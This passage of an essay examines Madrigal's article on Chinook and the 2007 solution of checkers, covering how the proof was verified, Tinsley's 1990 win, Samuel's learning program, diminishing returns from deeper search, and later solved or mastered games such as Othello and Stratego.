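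Gilbert did repeat it, and by 2005 he had confirmed all of the nine-piece database and 30 per cent of the ten-piece one, and was still checking the rest. He completed his own ten-piece database in just under a year, and The Checker Maven's *10-Piece Endgame Database Now Available* announced its release to players.

The forward search has had less outside checking. While working on the White Doctor opening, the team used the University of Alberta's *Historical News* page to ask players to look for flaws. It acknowledged there that some lines with a huge advantage stopped before reaching a proven win. The team thought it had finished the opening in August 2004, then found that it had wrongly left out positions in which one side was seven or more checkers ahead. It fixed this by January 2005. The team also wrote a second solver, which confirmed many of the results. The results also agreed with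 a standard checkers manual on all 428 positions the manual gave for the opening, though the proof had not settled every one of them exactly.

The 2007 paper also argues that a mistake would probably not matter. An error 40 ply into the game would have to affect the result of every choice back to the start, and the chance of that is "vanishingly small". Schaeffer sounded less relaxed in a New Scientist interview quoted in Boing Boing's *Checkers mathematically solved* (2007), where he said that a mistake made ten years earlier would have made all the later work wrong. Both can be true, because a single bad result in the forward search is likely to be made irrelevant by the alternatives, but an error in a database can spread to the larger ones built on it. The paper's argument also applies best to isolated errors. A bug that repeats the same mistake in thousands of positions is more dangerous,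 and the 2001 comparison had exposed errors on that scale.

Later work shows how easily such bugs can go unnoticed. In *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (2025), Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering used Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematically whether code does what its author specified. They studied alpha-beta programs that save time by reusing stored results when a position comes up again. They proved one common version correct, but found a case in which another, widely known version returns a value that no legitimate search could justify.

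They did not examine the checkers proof. Their model also leaves out repeated positions, which were a particular danger for Schaeffer's team. A repetition counts as a draw in checkers, so a stored "draw" may be right after one sequence of moves and wrong after another. Two members of the team developed a new method to handle this problem.

The result is very probably right. Experts had believed for decades that checkers was a draw, outsiders have checked much of the database, and only a large and unlucky error would change the answer. Jaap van den Herik, a computer scientist who had seen the details, told Scientific American that it was "close to 100 percent". But a complete formal check, of the kind Wesselink and colleagues made for much smaller programs, would be stronger evidence.

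### After checkers

The 2007 paper predicted that Othello, the disc-flipping game, would be the next game solved. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved that it too is a draw. Takizawa chose 2,587 early positions and predicted the result of each. If all the predictions were right, the game had to be a draw. An improved version of an existing Othello program then confirmed them using alpha-beta search. It examined about 1.5×10^18 positions, some 15,000 times the estimate for the forward search in checkers. This is also a weak solution, and Takizawa says the program may fail to punish a blunder.

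Takizawa suggests that chess might also be solved, but perhaps only after a theoretical breakthrough. Nobody had announced a solution by December 2026. Chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers. A reader of Aaronson's blog quoted Schaeffer as saying that computers a billion times faster "won't make a dent in chess", and that quantum computing might be the answer. Aaronson replied that quantum computers would reduce the work of solving such games to about its square root, and that there was no evidence they could do better for chess.

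## What the article says about expertise, search and artificial intelligence

Madrigal bases much of his argument about minds and machines on the only game Chinook lost in its 1990 exhibition match against Tinsley.

### The tenth game

The first nine games in Edmonton were draws. In the tenth, as Schaeffer played Chinook's tenth move, Tinsley looked up in surprise and said, "You're going to regret that." The screen showed a small advantage for Chinook, but several moves later it had gone, and the score then moved in Tinsley's favour until Schaeffer resigned. Tinsley wrote in his notes that by move 11 he had seen to the end of the game and knew he would win. Schaeffer later ran the position through the computer and found that Chinook's tenth move did lose against perfect play, but that a program would have to look about 60 ply ahead to discover it.

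Schaeffer's figures vary. In his 1996 memorial essay, he wrote that Chinook was searching 20 ply deep and needed 60. *How Checkers Was Solved* gives 16 to 17 and 64. The newer figure for Chinook's search is more plausible, because the program averaged at least 19 ply in London on a computer that Schaeffer said in 1992 had deepened its search by up to two ply. Either way, Chinook fell at least 40 ply short.

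Schaeffer told Madrigal he was "absolutely stunned", and asked how anyone could compete with a player who knew such a thing at once. Madrigal does not answer the question. He calls Tinsley's gift for checkers "almost like an artificial intelligence" because it was narrow and exceptionally powerful, and contrasts it with Tinsley's plain life away from the board.

In 1996 Schaeffer attributed Tinsley's "sixth sense" to memory and experience built up over years of study, and concluded that strong chess players have it too. After their first game in 1990, Tinsley had recited games from the 1940s in the same opening, sometimes naming the opponent, the date or the place.

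Chinook had to search 60 ply because its evaluation function could not identify the position as lost. Someone who has studied thousands of similar positions may recognise the danger without searching. Carlini (2026) similarly writes in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* that chess grandmasters examine about as many moves as amateurs, but pick the critical ones and judge them better.

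Tinsley also calculated. After game 25 in London, he demonstrated a long winning line that Chinook had given up a checker to avoid. In game 26, he had already checked that a possible six-piece ending was a draw. But he could be wrong, as he was after game 23, when he was upset at having missed a win until Chinook's analysis showed him that there wasn't one. So he may have seen the end of the tenth game, at least along the main lines, but the only evidence of how much he saw is what he wrote after winning.

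Schaeffer compared Tinsley to a machine in 1992, 25 years before Madrigal did. He wrote that Tinsley was "more a machine than Chinook", because Tinsley played with perfect logic and an infallible memory while Chinook played like an arrogant young master. The remark comes from his account of the second day, and over the next eight games Tinsley missed a win and twice made a losing mistake.

Chinook depended on searching enormous numbers of positions and looking up endings. Tinsley played more like AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in that both combined trained judgement with selective search.

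"Narrow" fits Tinsley less well, because a narrow program can do only the task it was built for. Tinsley had a doctorate in mathematics, and Propp reports that he received job offers from Florida State and from the University of Alberta, where Schaeffer later worked. His academic supervisor wrote to Schaeffer that Tinsley would probably have been a brilliant mathematician without checkers. Madrigal includes that letter, although he has already called Tinsley "pretty ordinary in all else".

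### Two men, or a team and a champion

Reporters presented the matches as quick human wits against brute computing power. Madrigal writes that Tinsley and Schaeffer both saw them as a battle between two men, each of whom had "prepared and tuned a unique instrument" to beat the other.

People chose the checkers knowledge that went into Chinook. After games 5 and 7 in London, the team realised that the program underestimated the danger of a king attacking checkers from behind. They wrote new knowledge to correct this and added it before game 13, after testing it overnight. Chinook won game 14, in which that knowledge could have mattered, though Schaeffer never learned whether it had. The team also tried to mislead Tinsley. Before Boston they changed the program's style of play, and in the warm-up events they made it pause over moves already in its opening book so that nobody could tell how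 large the book was.

Both Schaeffer and Tinsley had help. Madrigal often refers to Schaeffer's team but names nobody else on it. Norman Treloar, the team's checkers expert, designed Chinook's knowledge of the game and went through its opening book by hand. Schaeffer wrote in 1992 that Treloar had contributed more than anyone. Robert Lake did most of the work on the endgame databases, and Paul Lu wrote the software that let the processors share a search. Martin Bryant supplied the much larger opening book used in Boston. According to Propp, Bryant was also the best checkers player on the team, and the four members in Boston had together put in tens of thousands of hours. Lafferty trained with Tinsley for two weeks before London.

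Schaeffer often couldn't follow the games Chinook was playing. In game 8, one of its moves horrified him because it seemed to lose a checker, and it took him quite a while to see why it didn't. In game 32, he couldn't bear to watch, so he left Treloar at the board and went to find his wife and daughter. Propp noticed that when the team said "we", they often included Chinook.

Madrigal doesn't keep to the idea of a contest between two men either. He quotes Schaeffer on his sadness after game 8, when Schaeffer realised that computers would soon be supreme. Madrigal adds that Schaeffer might have won "but the humans have lost", which treats the match as one between humans and computers.

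### Would a perfect program have beaten Tinsley?

Madrigal writes that after Tinsley died, the only way to prove that Chinook could have beaten him was "to beat the game itself". Schaeffer told Madrigal that "we would have beaten Tinsley because he was only almost perfect".

This has some merit, because a player who never loses should eventually come out ahead of one who occasionally does. Tinsley made losing mistakes in two games in London and came close to losing the second game in Boston.

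A program that cannot lose can still win only if its opponent makes a mistake. In 1992 Schaeffer wrote that the trick was to create positions with more opportunities for the opponent to make one. The 2007 proof doesn't show how to do that. Schaeffer and Lake had added a fourth level, "ultra-strongly solved", to Allis's three levels of solving a game. It requires a strategy that improves the chances of beating a fallible opponent. The 2007 result is a weak solution, two levels below that.

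Tinsley lost two of the 66 games he played in his five known meetings with Chinook, or about 3 per cent. At that rate, his chance of losing at least one game in a 30-game match would be 1 − (64/66)^30, or about 60 per cent. He had lost only five games in more than a thousand against people, most of whom were playing for a draw. At half a per cent a game, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. This calculation is rough, because games are not all equally risky, but it shows that a perfect program that set few traps might well have drawn every game. A drawn match in Boston would have left Tinsley champion, under the same rule that let Chinook keep its title when it later drew a match with Lafferty.

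The program that played in Boston also had a bug. While repairing it after the US championship earlier that month, the team had accidentally written "and" where the code needed "or". Tinsley might have benefited from the mistake if his match had continued. It made Chinook lose a game against Lafferty in the match that replaced Tinsley's, and the team didn't find it for another two months.

The proof doesn't settle most of the three-move openings used in title matches. Of the 19 openings listed in the 2007 paper, seven are draws and one is a loss for Black. For the other eleven, the team showed only that Black can't win. Propp notes that some tournament openings give one side a significant advantage. For most of them, the paper doesn't guarantee that even the 2007 program could draw with the weaker side.

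Chinook's results are better evidence for Schaeffer's view than the proof is. In 1992 the program lost seven of 99 tournament and match games. In 1994 and 1995 it lost one of 196 games against masters, grandmasters and other strong programs. Tinsley would probably have struggled to win in Boston, but he would not necessarily have lost. The team admitted in 1996 that who was better remained unresolved.

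In a 2024 University of Alberta interview, *Reflections on a 40-year career from an AI pioneer*, Schaeffer added the missing condition when he said that checkers is a draw, "but the opponent has to play perfectly!" This condition is stricter than necessary, because the opponent can play plenty of second-best moves and still draw, as long as none of them loses.

### Samuel's program and what Chinook left out

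Madrigal places Chinook on "the long arc" of artificial intelligence, between Arthur Samuel's checkers program and DeepMind's machines. He adds that Schaeffer saw his own work as completing Samuel's dream.

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how Samuel's program worked. The program usually looked at least three ply ahead, and further if a capture was pending. Like many later programs, it scored the positions it reached and chose its move by minimax, but unlike most of them it also learned.

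One method was rote learning, in which the program saved positions from its games along with the scores its search had produced. If it looked three ply ahead in a later game and reached a saved position whose score already took account of three more ply, it was effectively looking six ply ahead. It then saved the position it had searched from with this better score, which later games could build on.

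The other method adjusted the evaluation function. Samuel supplied a list of features that might matter, without saying how much each was worth or even whether it was good or bad. The program worked out the weights by playing against a fixed copy of itself. Samuel did insist that having more pieces than the opponent was good. He noted that if the sign of that feature were reversed, the program would only get better at giving its pieces away. A program could learn to play better than its author in eight to ten hours of play. He "consistently resisted" giving it standard openings or other human advice.

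Samuel's program was never close to championship strength. Schaeffer and Lake report that in 1965 it lost all eight games against Hellman and Oldbury. Madrigal blames a shortage of computing power and data, and quotes Samuel's admission of "limited progress" after another decade of work. The quotation is a little unfair, because in Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) the phrase describes work on particular techniques, including learning from published games. Samuel reports in the same paper that the program's play had greatly improved, though it still couldn't beat masters. Hardware wasn't the only obstacle, since Samuel admitted he had no idea how to make the program good enough to challenge the champion.

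Madrigal leaves out the most famous game played by Samuel's program, its 1962 win against Robert Nealy, a blind player from Connecticut. Nealy had made a trivial mistake, and he won a match against the program a year later, but the press had already declared that computers were better than people at checkers. Three decades later, according to Propp, researchers who judged Schaeffer's funding applications often still believed this. Schaeffer was still answering the claim in 2026, in a chapter of *The Games that Computers (and Humans) Play* called "1994: Didn't Samuel Solve that Game?" (Schaeffer 2026).

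Chinook kept Samuel's search and scoring but not his learning. The team tried to set the scoring weights automatically, using linear equations, neural networks and genetic algorithms. None of these worked as well as tuning by hand, though similar methods had succeeded in Othello and backgammon. In 2007 the team presented its proof as evidence that search can be powerful with very little knowledge. DeepMind succeeded by combining search with learning.

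Plaat, who was trained in the older approach, describes the change as a series of paradigm shifts. In 2006 Go programmers began to sample moves at random instead of trying to examine them all. In the next decade they took up neural networks, which most game programmers had considered too slow and inaccurate. So Chinook and DeepMind's programs both descend from Samuel's work, but DeepMind's did not develop from Chinook.

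Schaeffer has a stronger link to modern AI research than Chinook does. He says on his web page *About Me* that in 2001 he was one of four people who made the case for the Alberta government to fund a machine learning centre. The centre is now Amii, one of Canada's three national AI institutes. Madrigal mentions that DeepMind had chosen the University of Alberta for its first research office abroad, but not that Schaeffer had helped build up the field there.

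### Is deeper always better?

Schaeffer told Madrigal that, as in chess, "deeper was always better". In the 1990s his team had reported that in checkers the benefit shrank as the search got deeper, and that searching deeper now helped Chinook little. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, contrasted this with earlier chess experiments, where a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent scored roughly 80 per cent of the points. The checkers programmer Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, thought the team's 40-game matches were too short to prove anything, but he got the same result when he repeated the experiment with his own program and much longer matches.

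Schaeffer's remark isn't strictly false, because smaller gains are still gains, but it is misleading about the tenth game. With eight possible moves a turn, going from 17 to 60 ply would multiply the work of even an ideal alpha-beta search by about 10^19, so a faster computer wouldn't have solved the problem. Chinook needed better judgement, and in 1996 the team said that further improvement would have to come from knowledge. They could praise search again in 2007 because a proof follows each line until the result is certain, so it doesn't ultimately depend on judging unclear positions.

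Carlini has since measured how much judgement and better programming add to a chess engine's strength. He ran a modern engine on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a desktop processor from 1995, against a 1996 engine on modern hardware. The modern engine won 78 games, drew 17 and lost five. Carlini attributes 720 of the 1,335 rating points between old and new to better programming. One improvement is a neural network that evaluates positions. Training it takes modern computers, so programmers in the 1990s could not have built the same engine, but they lacked ideas as well as computing power.

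The best recent support for Madrigal's account comes from Stratego, a board wargame in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. Ordinary minimax doesn't work because neither player knows the full position. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos that learned by playing against itself, while a second network learned to guess the hidden pieces. Before each move, the program tests its options against many of these guesses and adjusts its choice. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, by 15 wins to one with four draws, although he had three weeks to look for weaknesses and the program did not adapt to him. Training cost a few thousand dollars. Samuel's method of learning from self-play and Chinook's method of looking ahead turned out to work best together.

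### Sounding the depth

Tinsley compared chess to a vast open ocean and checkers to "a bottomless well". Madrigal ends the article by replying that Schaeffer, as an engineer, knew that no well is bottomless, "and humans will always sound the depth".

Sounding water means measuring its depth, traditionally with a weighted line. Madrigal's image suits the proof, perhaps better than he realised, because a sounding gives the depth at only one spot. Schaeffer's team found the result from the starting position but left most other positions unsolved.

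The sentence can also mean that people will always want to understand things fully. That seems likely, and it fits both Tinsley, who spent his life studying the game, and Schaeffer. It could also mean that humans will be the ones who work things out, but that reading has held up poorly. For checkers, people chose the question, invented the method and wrote the code, and the resulting program could do nothing else. By late 2026, general-purpose AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and finding much of the argument themselves. Language models also wrote the code for Carlini's chess experiment, though Carlini chose the question.

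Schaeffer told the University of Alberta in 2024 that all his predictions about AI had been wrong because they were too conservative, and that he would have guessed a tool like ChatGPT was perhaps a decade away. He worried that governments were slow to react, and wanted the public to learn what AI is and isn't. He had little patience with television shows about robots conquering the world, and was looking forward to a driverless car for the boring road from Edmonton to Calgary. He acknowledged that people could use AI to do terrible things but said, without giving an argument, that he firmly believed humankind would follow the right path.
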